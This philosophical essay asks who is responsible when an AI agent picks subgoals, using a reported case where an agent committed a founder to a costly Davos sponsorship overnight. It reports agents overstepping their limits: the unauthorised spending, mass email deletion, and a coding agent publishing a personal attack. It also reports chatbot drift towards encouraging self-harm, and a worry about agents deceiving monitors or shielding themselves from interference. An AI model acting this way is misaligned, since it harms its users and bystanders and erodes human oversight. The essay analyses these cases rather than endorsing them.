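# Who Is Responsible for the Subgoals an AI System Chooses

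## From a stated goal to a chosen subgoal

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing and carrying out actions with tools such as a web browser or an email account. The person who tells it what to achieve, the goal-setter, leaves some or all of the means open, so the agent adopts subgoals, which are intermediate aims that serve the goal. Sometimes the agent chooses a subgoal that the goal-setter would never have picked, and people then ask whose decision it was and who should answer for it. Answering one of these questions does not settle the other.

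### The Davos sponsorship

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), a paper on the law of civil wrongs, recounts a case that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a San Francisco technology startup, asked an AI agent to arrange for him to speak at the World Economic Forum, the annual gathering of political and business leaders in Davos, Switzerland, or at least to get him some meetings. While he slept, the agent wrote to people connected with the event and negotiated with a Swiss businessman. By morning it had overstepped his instructions and committed him to a corporate sponsorship that cost 24,000 Swiss francs (roughly $31,000). Heyneman said that he could not pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

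According to CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*, the agent came from Tasklet, a company whose agents automate routine business tasks. CBS News puts the sum at $30,000 and calls it a fee for a speaking slot, while Yao calls it a sponsorship. The difference matters a little, because a fee would pay for exactly what Heyneman asked for, while a sponsorship is a separate purchase that happened to lead to it. Both accounts rest on the *Times* report, and Yao's is more detailed. In both, the agent committed Heyneman to spending money he did not have.

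Andrew Lee, Tasklet's founder, told CBS News that problems of this kind can arise when a prompt gives the agent conflicting instructions. Lee has a product to defend, but his remark has some merit. How much of a choice is the agent's own depends partly on how much the prompt already specified and whether the prompt was coherent.

### How an agent arrives at a subgoal

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. If a user asks for a draft email, the model writes one and the user decides whether to send it. To make an agent, engineers put the model inside a program called a scaffold, which gives it tools and runs it in a loop. On each pass, the model receives the instruction, a description of the tools and a record of what has happened so far. It then produces a next step, such as a few lines of planning or a request to search the web or send a message. The scaffold executes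 any request, adds the result to the record and runs the model again.

Yao describes a timeline. At t₀ the user gives the instruction, and at t₁ the agent breaks it into subgoals. From t₂ to tₙ the agent selects and runs tools, evaluates the results, and may revise its subgoals in response to those results or to further instructions. Heyneman's night probably followed this pattern. The instruction was to get a speaking slot or meetings. The agent broke that down into finding people with some influence over the event, getting their contact details and writing to them. Once the businessman answered, the agent could replace "find someone who can offer a slot" with "reach terms with this man", and the next subgoal could be "accept the sponsorship". Heyneman had not included that last subgoal in the instruction, and the agent may have formed it only during the correspondence.

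Sometimes a model writes out its subgoals in a plan, and sometimes an observer can only infer them from the sequence of tool calls. When engineers say that an agent "chooses" or "decides", they mean that the model's processing produced one step when others were possible. People disagree about whether this is a decision in the sense that a person makes one.

AI agents are meant to choose their own subgoals. In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), the computer scientist Chai and the philosopher Railton point out that a user may be unable to specify every step in advance. A driverless taxi would be useless if the passenger had to dictate each turn of the wheel, and it must sometimes react faster than any human could approve. An agent asked for a cinema ticket might check the listings, read reviews, consult what it knows of the person's tastes and buy the ticket without further prompting. A household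 robot that keeps the kitchen stocked would have to learn what the family eats, inspect the fridge, set aside expired food and find suppliers.

Chai and Railton treat agency as a profile of seven capacities, each a matter of degree: representing the environment, having goals, attaching expected values to possible actions, selecting among those actions, planning and self-monitoring over time, learning from results, and doing all of this without outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and turns itself on when dust builds up has these capacities to a low degree. Agents built on language models have them to a higher degree, but people still set most of their end goals, and their freedom lies in forming subgoals and carrying out plans. Chai and Railton worry that this is enough freedom for an agent to adopt subplans such as protecting itself from human interference, deceiving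 the people who monitor it, and quietly diverting resources to itself, each of which could serve a harmless goal.

### How much people hand over

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what would count as done) but only 20% of the execution decisions (such as which files to change and which commands to run). Claude took around ten actions per prompt on average, and sometimes over a hundred.

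These numbers come from a model's reading of transcripts, and they cover only interactive sessions, in which a person was around to steer, whereas Heyneman was asleep. They do show that goals and means do not divide neatly between human and machine. Users settled a fair number of the means, and Claude made about 30% of the decisions about what to do, how to approach it and when it was finished. The people who understood the task best also left the most steps to the agent, so leaving the means open is not in itself a sign of carelessness. Each prompt set off about twelve actions in sessions that Anthropic rated as expert, compared with five in novice sessions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that since August 2026 an automated check, rather than the user, has reviewed each action by default on most of the company's plans.

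*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, measures how hard a task an agent can manage. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then calculates the task length at which an agent should succeed half the time. This "time horizon" measures task difficulty, though people often mistake it for how long an agent can work alone. METR updated its measurements in November 2026 with new results on public models (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

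AI models are weaker at judgement. METR had models design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding what a place at Davos is worth, and whether this founder would want it at that price, also takes judgement, and no test suite can check the answer. Lee told CBS News that Tasklet does not recommend its agents for shopping, and that he prefers to control where his own money goes.

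### Who fixes the goal and who fixes the means

Sometimes the human fixes both the goal and the subgoals. Yao gives the examples of text editing, a calculator and a search query, where the user supplies a specific input, gets a bounded output and decides what to do with it. If Heyneman had picked the recipients, written the emails and used a language model only to correct his grammar, the model would have had no subgoals to choose.

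Most of the dispute arises when the human fixes only the goal, as in "Book me a flight" or Heyneman's request. People often add constraints, such as a budget or a deadline, and each one removes some of the options. If enough constraints are added, only one route remains, and the human has in effect fixed the means as well. The difference between fixing only the goal and fixing the means too is therefore one of degree.

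A system can also replace the goal it was given with a new one. Yao calls this autonomous drift and illustrates it with a scenario drawn from lawsuits against Character Technologies, a company that offers chatbot companions. Over long conversations with a vulnerable user, a chatbot gradually starts encouraging self-harm. The user never asked for that, and it does not help achieve anything the user did ask for.

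Yao would distinguish an unauthorised means from a substituted goal by checking the interaction log for a chain of declared subgoals or tool calls that shows how the harmful step was meant to serve the user's goal. If the chain is there, the step was an unauthorised means. If it is missing, or if the system was pursuing a new final aim that it never put to the user, the system had substituted the goal. By this test, the sponsorship was a means if the log shows that the agent agreed to it as a way of getting Heyneman into Davos.

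Other cases are harder to sort. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its contribution. The agent's operator had reportedly told it to find bugs, propose fixes, respond to comments and blog, and had not read the post before it was published. Yao treats the episode as ordinary delegation at first, a shift towards drift when the agent wrote the attack, and a delegated step without confirmation when the agent published it. One could also read the attack as pressure to get the code accepted, which would make it a means throughout. If "means" is defined loosely enough, almost any act can count as a means to almost any goal. The distinction between means and drift is still worth keeping, because it is at least plausible that a goal-setter has some share in choosing a step that serves their goal, and much less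 plausible when the step serves a different one.

### What "responsible" can mean

The claim that Heyneman was responsible for the sponsorship could mean several things. The weakest is that he caused it. His instruction made a difference, but so did Tasklet's software, the businessman's offer, and many other factors.

A stronger claim is that Heyneman was the author of the decision, meaning that his own reasoning about what to do settled on this option. He was plainly the author of the decision to seek a place at Davos, but it is contested whether he was also the author of the decision to buy a sponsorship. Authorship does not by itself bring moral responsibility. A three-year-old who decides to cut her sister's hair is the author of that decision, but sensible adults don't blame her as they would a grown woman.

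The girl's parents may have to explain and apologise. Although they did not make the decision, they are answerable, meaning that other people can properly demand an account from them and expect them to put things right. They are not necessarily blameworthy, that is, deserving of criticism or resentment for what happened, though they might be if they had left the scissors on the floor.

Legal liability is a separate question of whom a court can order to pay or to bear some other legal consequence, and the law sometimes imposes it on people who did nothing wrong. An agreement can also shift the cost of a mistake to someone who did not make it. CBS News reports that American Express has promised to protect eligible customers from charges that result from an AI agent's error. Yao's legal analysis of the Davos payment covers the companies behind the agent as well as Heyneman.

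Blame usually requires control and knowledge. Both conditions go back to Aristotle, who excused what people do under compulsion or through ignorance. The control condition requires that a person could guide what happened or prevent it. A driver whose well-maintained brakes suddenly fail does not meet this condition. The knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, what they were doing and what would likely result. This condition is not met by a host who serves nuts to a guest who has kept a nut allergy secret.

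Either condition can be met at an earlier time. A driver who falls asleep at the wheel has no control at the moment of the crash, but had it when deciding to drive while exhausted. Heyneman likewise had control before he went to sleep. His responsibility depends on which limits he could have set on the agent, such as a rule that it ask before spending, and whether he had reason to think he needed them. Whether he meets the knowledge condition depends on how specifically the event is described. He could hardly have predicted a 24,000-franc sponsorship through this particular businessman, but he could much more easily have foreseen that an agent free to write to strangers might agree to something expensive. Yao notes a similar disagreement among lawyers, some of whom think it is enough that the general kind of failure is foreseeable.

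### Plans with gaps in them

Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) offers the most developed philosophical vocabulary for describing how people get from a goal to the means of achieving it. In Bratman's planning theory, an intention is a commitment rather than just a strong desire. It belongs to a larger plan and guides what a person goes on to think about and do. Such plans are usually partial, in that they fix an end and leave the means for later.

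Suppose a woman decides in March to visit her brother in Lisbon in the first week of June. She does not yet know whether she will fly or take the train, or where she will stay. Because she intends to go, she now has to work out how to get there, and her answer will be a subplan, a more specific plan that fills in part of the first. Her intention also rules out options that conflict with it. When a friend invites her to a wedding in Oslo that same week, she treats the week as taken. Most importantly, her intention settles whether she is going, so she can stop deliberating, ask for the week off and let her brother buy concert tickets. She can still change her mind if he falls ill, but without a reason like that she does not need to reconsider.

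A person's plans also have to fit her beliefs. If she knows she has 300 euros to spend, she will not seriously consider a 900-euro flight. If Heyneman had handled the correspondence himself, he would have rejected the sponsorship at once because he believed he could not pay for it. The agent filled the gap in his plan without applying that test, either because it lacked the information or because it gave the information too little weight. Philosophers of action disagree about whether his intention to get to Davos still included the means the agent found.

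There are four positions on cases like this one. On the instrument view, the agent is a tool, its subgoals are Heyneman's decisions, and he answers for them. On the partnership view, Heyneman and the agent acted together, and the sponsorship belongs to their joint activity, not to either of them alone. Those who see a responsibility gap hold that someone ought to be responsible for the harm but that no one, human or machine, meets the conditions. Others hold that the agent made the decision, because its own processing settled on the sponsorship while Heyneman slept, and they treat whether anyone could blame it as a separate question.

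## The view that the AI system is an instrument of the goal-setter

On the instrument view, Heyneman used an AI agent much as he might have used a van, and people are responsible for what they do with the things they use. An obvious objection is that AI agents, unlike vans, can plan, reflect, learn and operate other software. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes them as actors in society rather than mere tools for this reason. The best defence of the instrument view comes from the philosopher Sebastian Köhler. In *Instrumental Robots* (2020), he grants that some AI systems act and decide, but argues that people can still use them as instruments, as they already use horses and guard dogs.

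### Agents that people use

Köhler argues that an agent needs states that represent how things are, states that specify how things should be, and the capacity to act when the two don't match. It doesn't matter whether these are implemented in neurons or circuits. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, qualifies because it represents the board, aims to win, and picks moves that tend to produce a win. Heyneman's agent plausibly qualifies too, because it kept track of who had replied, aimed to get a place at Davos, and sent messages to further that goal.

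A minimal agent has agency in this sense but, like an animal or a young child, lacks the capacities needed for moral responsibility. Köhler assumes without argument that current AI systems are minimal agents, an assumption most philosophers writing on the subject share. He also accepts Sven Nyholm's point in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2017) that these systems exercise supervised agency, meaning that they pursue a goal under rules while some authority can stop them or take over. Nyholm infers that the human and the machine act together, which Köhler denies.

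People ride horses to get somewhere, train dogs to find drugs, and keep cats to control mice. These animals all have goals and make choices of a sort. But if a guard dog mauls a postman, we don't think the dog's choice excuses the humans. We ask whether the breeder trained it properly and whether the owner left the gate open. Köhler doesn't offer a complete theory of the norms behind such questions, but his examples illustrate enough of those norms to work out what duties developers and users of AI agents would have.

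Some of these norms concern training. Anyone who sells a police dog must have trained it well enough for police work and made reasonable checks that the training worked. The developer of an AI agent would have to test it on the jobs it is sold for, including negotiation if it can write to strangers. The buyer, in turn, has a duty to use it only for those jobs. A handler shouldn't take a sniffer dog to a riot, and a user should hesitate before giving an agent made for routine office work a negotiation over money.

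A trainer must also give the handler reasonable control over the dog, so that it lets go when called. Similarly, developers must build in ways to stop the agent and limit what it can do. Yao lists several, including spending caps, previews of the agent's next actions, and explicit approvals, though Yao derives them from a theory of cooperation rather than of tool use. Users then have to switch these controls on and should not alter the system in ways that make it more dangerous.

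Sellers of a dangerous animal have to warn the buyer about it and make sure the buyer can handle it. By analogy, an AI developer should explain plainly what the agent might do without asking, and the user should find out before relying on it. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes a fairly hard line, holding that a user with mistaken expectations remains responsible unless the tool delivers less than a best effort to keep its advertised promises. Under that rule, the user's responsibility depends heavily on what the advertising promised.

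Finally, a handler must keep an attack dog away from bystanders, and should not use it at all where the risk to them is too high or the likely injury too serious. An AI agent's bystanders include everyone it writes to. The Swiss businessman, for example, spent time negotiating with a program over a sponsorship its user could not pay for.

Köhler thinks that the norms for AI should be stricter than those for animals, because designers and users have more control over an AI system than over a dog. Others think this difference undermines the comparison. *Are robots like animals?* (2019), a post by the philosopher John Danaher on Philosophical Disquisitions, discusses Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio's objection that an owner only trains an animal, whereas people build the whole of a robot. They think a robot is therefore better seen as a manufactured product that is somewhat unpredictable.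 Danaher replies that domestic animals result from generations of selective breeding, and that engineers do not fully understand the systems they assemble. Understanding something also doesn't make a person responsible for it; biologists, for example, have mapped the neural circuitry of a tiny worm but aren't responsible for its behaviour.

Both sides of this dispute hold humans liable, so the instrument view can be correct whichever side is right. Danaher also makes a useful point about control. The neuroscientist José Delgado once stopped a charging bull by sending a radio signal to electrodes in its brain. Danaher suspects that dog owners aren't required to install something similar in their dogs mainly because it would be cruel. Köhler thinks that current AI systems probably have no morally relevant interests. If he is right, their developers don't have this reason to hold back, and we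 can expect them to build in much tighter control than we would accept for a dog.

### Machines that nobody can predict

Nyholm argues that people who use AI agents are not excused just because they had no way of knowing what the agent would do, as they often say. If you choose to use equipment that runs on a randomising algorithm, knowing that it is dangerous and that you can neither predict nor control it, other people can sensibly hold you responsible for the harm it does.

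Suppose a farmer buys a bird-scarer that fires pellets at random times and in random directions, and sets it up beside a public footpath. When it injures a walker, he can truthfully say he didn't know it would fire just then. But he knew he couldn't predict when it would fire, and although he didn't control the shot, he controlled whether such a machine stood beside the path.

Köhler extends the point to agents by comparing a dog with an indeterministic machine, each with a five per cent chance of harming a bystander. He sees no moral difference between using the dog and using the machine if the risk is the same. The dog's agency doesn't reduce its owner's responsibility, and Köhler sees no reason why an AI system's agency should reduce its user's.

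Unpredictability also covers more than one situation. No human can predict the moves of the best chess engines, but this does not matter because the moves can't hurt anyone. It is reckless to send an armed robot into battle knowing that nobody can predict how it will carry out its task. The makers of most products have tested them until they are reliable, but can't rule out a bad result. The same is true of a well-trained attack dog. If it bites the wrong person, its handler is often responsible, depending on how large the risk was, how bad the injury was, and whether the trainer did a proper job. Köhler calls the result an accident if the risk was low, the harm was modest and everybody took due care. Nobody is then responsible for it, and he does not think anybody ought to be.

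The argument covers only users who, like Nyholm's farmer, know that their equipment is dangerous. If the manufacturer had sold the farmer a "harmless" bird-scarer and hidden the test results, we would blame the manufacturer instead. So the argument rules out the excuse that the user could not predict the machine, but not the excuse that the user had no reason to think it dangerous. Nyholm also allows that technology might threaten human responsibility if its unpredictability came from a significant form of agency. Whether AI agents have that much agency is a large part of the dispute.

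### Choosing and misfiring

Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, describes the instrument view of autonomous weapons and explains why it doesn't satisfy him. On this view, an officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts the risk that shells will miss, and is responsible if they do. Similarly, if a weapon's makers have disclosed that it may attack the wrong targets, responsibility passes to whoever deploys it anyway. But Sparrow thinks the artillery comparison fits poorly when a weapon picks its own targets. If autonomy were only a kind of inaccuracy, weapons with more of it would be less dependable, yet people want smart weapons because they expect them to be more dependable. He compares these weapons to child soldiers. Sending a child to assassinate someone might be more reliable than dropping a bomb from a great height, but the commander still does not control what the child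 decides.

I think the instrument view is weakest here, and horses show why.

A horse may bolt, kick or refuse a fence, and its rider can list most of what might go wrong before setting out. But an AI agent, unlike a horse, can take an instruction like "get me into Davos", work out that money might help, and agree to a contract in its user's name. Köhler's five per cent case also assumes a known harm with a known probability. Heyneman's agent might have insulted somebody, revealed his business plans or bought a sponsorship, and he had no sensible way to estimate the probability of each. The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of the *New York Times* story about Davos, also reports that when Summer Yue, a researcher at Meta's AI lab, asked an agent to organise her email, it unexpectedly started deleting messages by the thousands.

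Use can explain responsibility for what the agent went on to do, as well as for running the risk. A man who fires into a crowd and kills someone does not control whom he hits, but we hold him responsible for the death because a death is what he risked. Heyneman controlled whether an agent that could negotiate with strangers would run all night. An unwanted commitment was one of the more obvious possible results, so other people can reasonably ask him to explain the sponsorship and put it right.

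It doesn't follow that the sponsorship was his decision. A rider who dozes while her horse takes the left fork has not decided to go left, even if she has to pay for the crops it tramples. Köhler's argument is about moral responsibility for harmful outcomes. People who call AI a tool often go further and treat the agent's subgoals as the user's own choices, but the comparison with animals does not support that.

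Comparing an AI agent to a dog also assumes that a user controls it. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that people tend to hold an agent's owner responsible, while the agents do not reliably behave as if they were accountable to that owner. It leaves open whether responsibility should lie with the owner, the person whose request triggered the behaviour, or the organisation that deployed the agent. The instrument view has a partial answer, since some of the blame for a guard dog that obeys burglars belongs to its trainer. The view is much less helpful when an agent has no owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an agent could keep operating after its owner dies, or that someone could hide their control of it behind anonymous shell companies. In the first case, it is hard to name anyone who is still using the agent.

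### More open goals, more care

A defender of the instrument view can reply that an open-ended goal calls for more care. This follows from the norms for animals, which become more demanding as the risk increases. An agent with more freedom to choose its means has more ways to cause harm, and each is harder to foresee. An agent told "Find me the cheapest flight to Zurich and show me" needs little supervision, but an agent that is told "Get me into Davos" and can send messages and make agreements needs limits on what it may spend and promise.

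Many users already seem to think this way. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, found that they gave it wide latitude for advice and low-stakes work but wanted to confirm actions that were irreversible and visible to outsiders. When they regretted delegating, they objected to actions they had not authorised rather than to incorrect output. These preferences don't establish a duty, and students may simply dislike embarrassment, but the actions they wanted to confirm are hard to undo and affect other people, which are good reasons for a duty of care. Andrew Lee, whose company built Heyneman's agent, gives similar advice in The Star: users can let the bot draft any number of emails, but shouldn't let it send one without checking with them.

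If users had to approve every step to be careful, they would have little reason to use an agent. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) notes that wider authority gives agents more opportunities to depart from what users expect, often in ways that users struggle to notice, and it looks for forms of oversight that don't require constant supervision. One such form would be to require approval for a few kinds of action, such as payments and promises, but users can only do this if the developer has built the option. Choosing an autonomous mode also doesn't mean accepting whatever happens. Yao argues that a user who knowingly chooses such a mode has authorised a relaxation of control, but gives the example of an agent that takes "send replies autonomously" as permission to invent defamatory claims about a third party. Yao would still call the agent's design defective unless it had used specific warnings,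 narrower permissions or a fresh check with the user before crossing that line.

The reply is less convincing about what users can know. Köhler holds people to stricter norms for AI systems than for animals partly because he thinks they can assess an AI system's risks better. That is doubtful for a general-purpose agent, though it may be true of a factory robot. Most adults have a fair idea of what a dog might do, but Kyle Wild, a software engineer who lets agents pay his parking tickets and text his friends, told the *Times* that an opinion about AI could be correct in June and wrong by August. It would be unfair to expect ordinary users to foresee more than they can, so developers, who can run the tests and set the defaults, have to provide much of the extra care that open goals require.

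### What Heyneman answers for

The Star reports that the agent went against Heyneman's original instructions when it agreed to pay. If he told it not to spend money, he took a sensible precaution, and the agent resembles a dog that ignores its recall command, which suggests that Tasklet is more responsible. If he asked for a speaking slot and never mentioned money, he left out an easy and fairly obvious limit. If he could have required the agent to check with him before sending messages, he should probably have done so before going to bed. If Tasklet did not offer that control, or made it hard to find, the company bears more of the responsibility.

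Even on the least favourable version of the facts, the blame is mild. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was mostly a bill Heyneman couldn't pay and some trouble for the organisers. Wild compares agents to human employees, who also make mistakes. But an employer can blame an employee who signs a contract without permission. If the agent is only an instrument, Heyneman can't pass any of the blame to it and can share the blame only with the company that made it.

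## The view that human and system act together

Sven Nyholm agrees that people usually answer for what their AI systems do, but his reason is that people work with these systems rather than just using them. Nyholm was writing in 2017 about automated cars and military robots, but his argument applies fairly easily to Heyneman's case. Heyneman started a project, the agent did nearly all the work, and Heyneman had the authority to call it off. On this view, he answers for the sponsorship as the partner in charge.

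### Playing with toys and raking leaves

Nyholm grades agency by what an agent can do. He begins with a simple robot imagined by the philosopher Philip Pettit, which roams a room looking for objects of a certain shape and drops them in a bucket. The robot has what Nyholm calls basic agency because it pursues a goal and responds to its surroundings. An agent that also follows rules while pursuing its goal has principled agency, like a footballer who wants to score but won't pick up the ball. If a referee can stop play, the footballer has supervised agency. A responsible agent can understand criticism and either defend what it did or change it. A supervisor can simply give orders, but two responsible agents owe each other reasons, and neither has to give in.

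An automated car has all of these except responsible agency. It steers towards a destination using its sensors and a model of the road, it keeps to the traffic rules, and a driver or engineer can override it. But it can't argue about whether it should have overtaken. Nyholm thinks a small child is similar, though the child can act in far more areas of life than the car can.

Language-model agents fit this comparison less well. If you ask one why it agreed to a sponsorship, it can give a reason, concede a fair objection and rewrite its plan. Nyholm defines his grades by function, so he can't dismiss this behavior just because it happens in software. He could still say that the agent doesn't understand the criticism, or that it gives in too easily to count as defending its position.

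Nyholm thinks that whether an activity is joint depends on who started it and whose goal it serves, and that supervision alone is not enough. A girl who plays with her toys while her parents keep an eye on her is acting on her own, because playing was her idea. But if her father tells her to rake the leaves and watches to see that she does it properly, Nyholm thinks they are doing the gardening together, even if she does most of the work. A car doesn't decide to go to the grocery store, and a military robot doesn't set the strategy it fights for, so Nyholm concludes that both collaborate with the people who set their goals.

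This shows whose project it was, but not much about a particular subgoal. Suppose the girl rakes up the leaves and tips them over the neighbour's fence. Her father started the raking, but using the fence was her idea. If he watches and lets her, we can fairly treat it as part of what they did together. That is much harder to say if he has gone indoors for a nap, and the same is true of Heyneman, who had gone to bed.

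### A bank robbery and two cars

Nyholm then imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank. The robbery is the adult's idea. The child carries the gun and does most of the work, while the adult watches, ready to give orders if necessary. We hold the adult responsible, because the adult started and supervised the robbery and is a responsible agent, which the child may not be. So the partner who does most of the work is not necessarily the one responsible for it.

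The companies involved in two crashes in 2016 drew opposite conclusions about responsibility. In February, one of Google's self-driving test cars hit a bus in California, injuring nobody, and Google accepted some responsibility. In May, a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck that its sensors had missed, and the man in the Tesla died. Tesla said that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Nyholm thinks each approach suits a different arrangement. If the person in the car supervises the driving and would take over when needed, that person is the responsible partner. If the makers monitor the car and keep updating it until it drives as they think it should, they are the main people responsible. With military robots, responsibility can likewise fall on the officers who deploy them or the engineers who adjust them.

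Many customers buy a car that the company continues to monitor and update. Nyholm says that such a car collaborates with both the customer and the company, and that we might say the customer sets the end while the company determines the means. By this analogy, Tasklet determined the means in Heyneman's case, but only in the weaker sense that it built an agent capable of choosing them. A carmaker works out in advance how hard the car should brake and how much room it should leave a cyclist. Nothing in the reports suggests that anyone at Tasklet had worked out when its agents should buy sponsorships.

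To locate the responsible human, Nyholm suggests asking:

- Who is supervising and controlling the car while it drives itself?
- Who can start it, take over from it or at least stop it?
- Whose preferences about driving style does it follow?
- Who is better placed to watch what it actually does on the road?
- Who understands how it works, at least in broad terms?

He would also ask who owns the car and what role each person plays, since some responsibilities come with ownership or a job rather than direct control.

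The answers for Heyneman's agent don't all point to the same party. Heyneman gave it the task and could have stopped it, though not while he was asleep. The companies that built it probably influenced how it negotiated more than he did, and Tasklet understood the software better than he did. Nyholm doesn't say how to weigh such answers, and admits that it is very difficult to decide which humans are most responsible. He also limits his argument to systems that people can control, or at least stop and update. He thinks there could be a genuine responsibility gap if people lost control of a robot altogether.

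More recent work extends the partnership to organisations. *Behind the Paper*, a post introducing an article on "co-agency" between humans and AI, proposes examining who takes the initiative, how much the system may decide, who oversees it, and how people attribute responsibility. Its author thinks accountability can weaken even when humans stay involved, because their roles become unclear.

### What it takes to do something together

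Two strangers on a crowded pavement constantly adjust to avoid bumping into each other, but they are not taking a walk together. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman tries to say what more it would take, using the same planning theory that explains how one person gets from a goal to the means. Two friends share an intention to travel to Boston together if they meet these conditions:

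1. Each intends that the two of them travel to Boston together. "Together" can mean as little as being on the same plane, since otherwise the definition would assume what it is supposed to explain.
2. Each intends that this happen partly through the other's intention. A man who plans to get his friend to Boston by throwing him into the boot of the car fails this condition.
3. Each intends that they travel by way of subplans that mesh, and by responding to each other along the way.
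4. Each will keep this intention, other things being equal, if and only if the other does. The trip might be no fun alone, or each might need the other's help, or they might have exchanged promises.
5. All of this is largely out in the open between them.

Subplans mesh when there is some way to carry out all of them. If one friend plans to leave on Friday and the other plans to fly, their subplans mesh, because they can fly on Friday. If one insists on flying and the other on driving, their subplans don't mesh until one of them changes plans. The friends can share an intention before they settle these details, but each must intend that their subplans eventually mesh.

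The conditions also explain why partners help each other. If one friend can't manage the luggage, the other has reason to carry some of it, because he intends that they both get to Boston.

The sponsorship hardly meshed with Heyneman's other plans, but he and the agent may still have shared an intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency* points out that Bratman requires people to intend that their subplans mesh, not to succeed in making them mesh.

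Other accounts of shared intention rule out present AI systems. Margaret Gilbert thinks that people who share an intention take on obligations to each other. These need not be moral obligations, but Köhler argues that only an agent with the capacities for moral responsibility could have them. John Searle thinks that each participant needs a "we-intention", of the form "we intend to do this", which he regards as a basic biological phenomenon. Bratman's account could more easily include AI systems. He doesn't think that shared intention requires obligations, and points out that the members of a string quartet could play together beautifully even if they all insisted that they owed each other nothing.

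Bratman's account needs some extension to cover Nyholm's cases, in which one partner is in charge. *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (2008) restricts the account to small groups without that kind of authority, so it covers a duet but not an orchestra with a conductor. The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro shows how to add a chain of command. As Köhler presents the extension, two agents act together in a hierarchy when they meet Bratman's conditions, one has authority over the other, and both know how that authority works. Both intend that the subordinate adopt orders as subplans and revise any other subplans to fit them.

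Suppose a head chef tells a cook to make a sauce without nuts. The cook adds this to his plan and rules out a satay. If the chef only says "make a sauce", the cook may choose one she would never have thought of, and they are still cooking together. But they share an intention only if he still cares whether his sauce fits the rest of her menu. So two agents can act together even when one leaves the means to the other, provided that the other tries to choose means that fit the rest of the plan.

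### Whether anyone intends to drive home together

Köhler objects that an automated car can do its job without anybody meeting these conditions. The passenger intends to use the car to get home, and the car, if it intends anything, intends to drive to a certain address. Neither has to intend that they drive home together. Adding a chain of command doesn't help, because Shapiro's extension keeps the requirement of a shared intention. Shapiro prefers a weaker condition, that participants accept a shared plan, but Köhler thinks the passenger and the car needn't do that either.

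This refutes Nyholm's inference from supervision to collaboration, at least if Bratman is right about what collaboration is. But Köhler treats Bratman's conditions as necessary, while Bratman claims only that they are sufficient and explicitly allows that other psychological mechanisms could also produce collaboration. So a car that fails the conditions might still be acting together with its passenger in some other way, which Nyholm would then have to explain.

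The bank robbery example also doesn't show that collaboration is what makes the adult responsible. Suppose the adult has told the child that they are playing a game and the gun is a toy. They no longer share an intention to rob the bank, but the adult is no less responsible. Blomberg, in *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action*, argues more generally that someone can be fully to blame for what another person freely does, simply by intentionally creating the conditions that cause it. Köhler also notes that we would ask Nyholm's questions about control and monitoring after an accident with any instrument. The same humans are often responsible on both views, so the views differ mainly about whose choice the subgoal was.

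Köhler was writing in 2020, mostly about cars and weapons, and his objection is less convincing for today's agents, which can ask for approval and revise their subgoals in response. Suppose that before contacting anyone, Heyneman's agent had asked him how much he would pay for a place at Davos. He says he can cover only his travel. The agent drops the paid options, looks for panels that need a speaker, and asks him for a short biography, which he writes. When an organiser asks for a different topic, the agent brings him three suggestions.

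Here the agent's plan includes things that Heyneman has to do, and it changes when he changes his mind. It also gives him what he needs to play his part. Bratman doesn't require partners to have complicated thoughts about each other's intentions, since a tendency to keep track of the other person's role and respond when something goes wrong may be enough. Köhler defines agency by function and concedes that an AI system could in principle meet Bratman's conditions, so he would need to say which function is missing here. One answer is that asking questions is not enough, since a navigation app asks whether you want to avoid toll roads and nobody thinks that you and the app are acting together.

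A better test is what the agent does when it could get the result without its user. If it intends the two of them to succeed partly through his intention, it can't treat his consent as an obstacle. An agent that buys a sponsorship in his name without asking, because that is the quickest way to get him a place, behaves a little like the man who puts his friend in the boot. The agent in the imagined case would do better on this test, as long as it kept asking him even when that was slow or he was likely to refuse.

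The human also has to intend that they do it together. Heyneman may have thought of the agent as a service, and someone who fills in a form for a service isn't necessarily collaborating with it. A user who spends a week developing a plan with an agent, and changes her ideas in response to its suggestions, is more plausibly acting together with it. So whether people act together with AI probably varies from user to user, and even between stages of the same job. For instance, Heyneman and the agent might have jointly decided which organisers to approach, and the agent might then have agreed to the sponsorship without him.

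### The illusion of a partner

Yao thinks that even the attentive agent would produce only a "functional illusion" of shared activity. It seems to respond to a partner when it adjusts its output to feedback, to have subplans that interlock with the user's when it breaks a goal into steps, and to be committed to the project when it keeps track of a long conversation. But Yao holds that current AI systems don't form we-intentions, have no normative commitments and can't take part in genuine common knowledge. Yao therefore uses Bratman's conditions to diagnose where an interaction went wrong, without claiming that the human and the AI ever met them. By that diagnosis, the subplans failed to interlock at Davos because the agent never asked Heyneman to approve the sponsorship.

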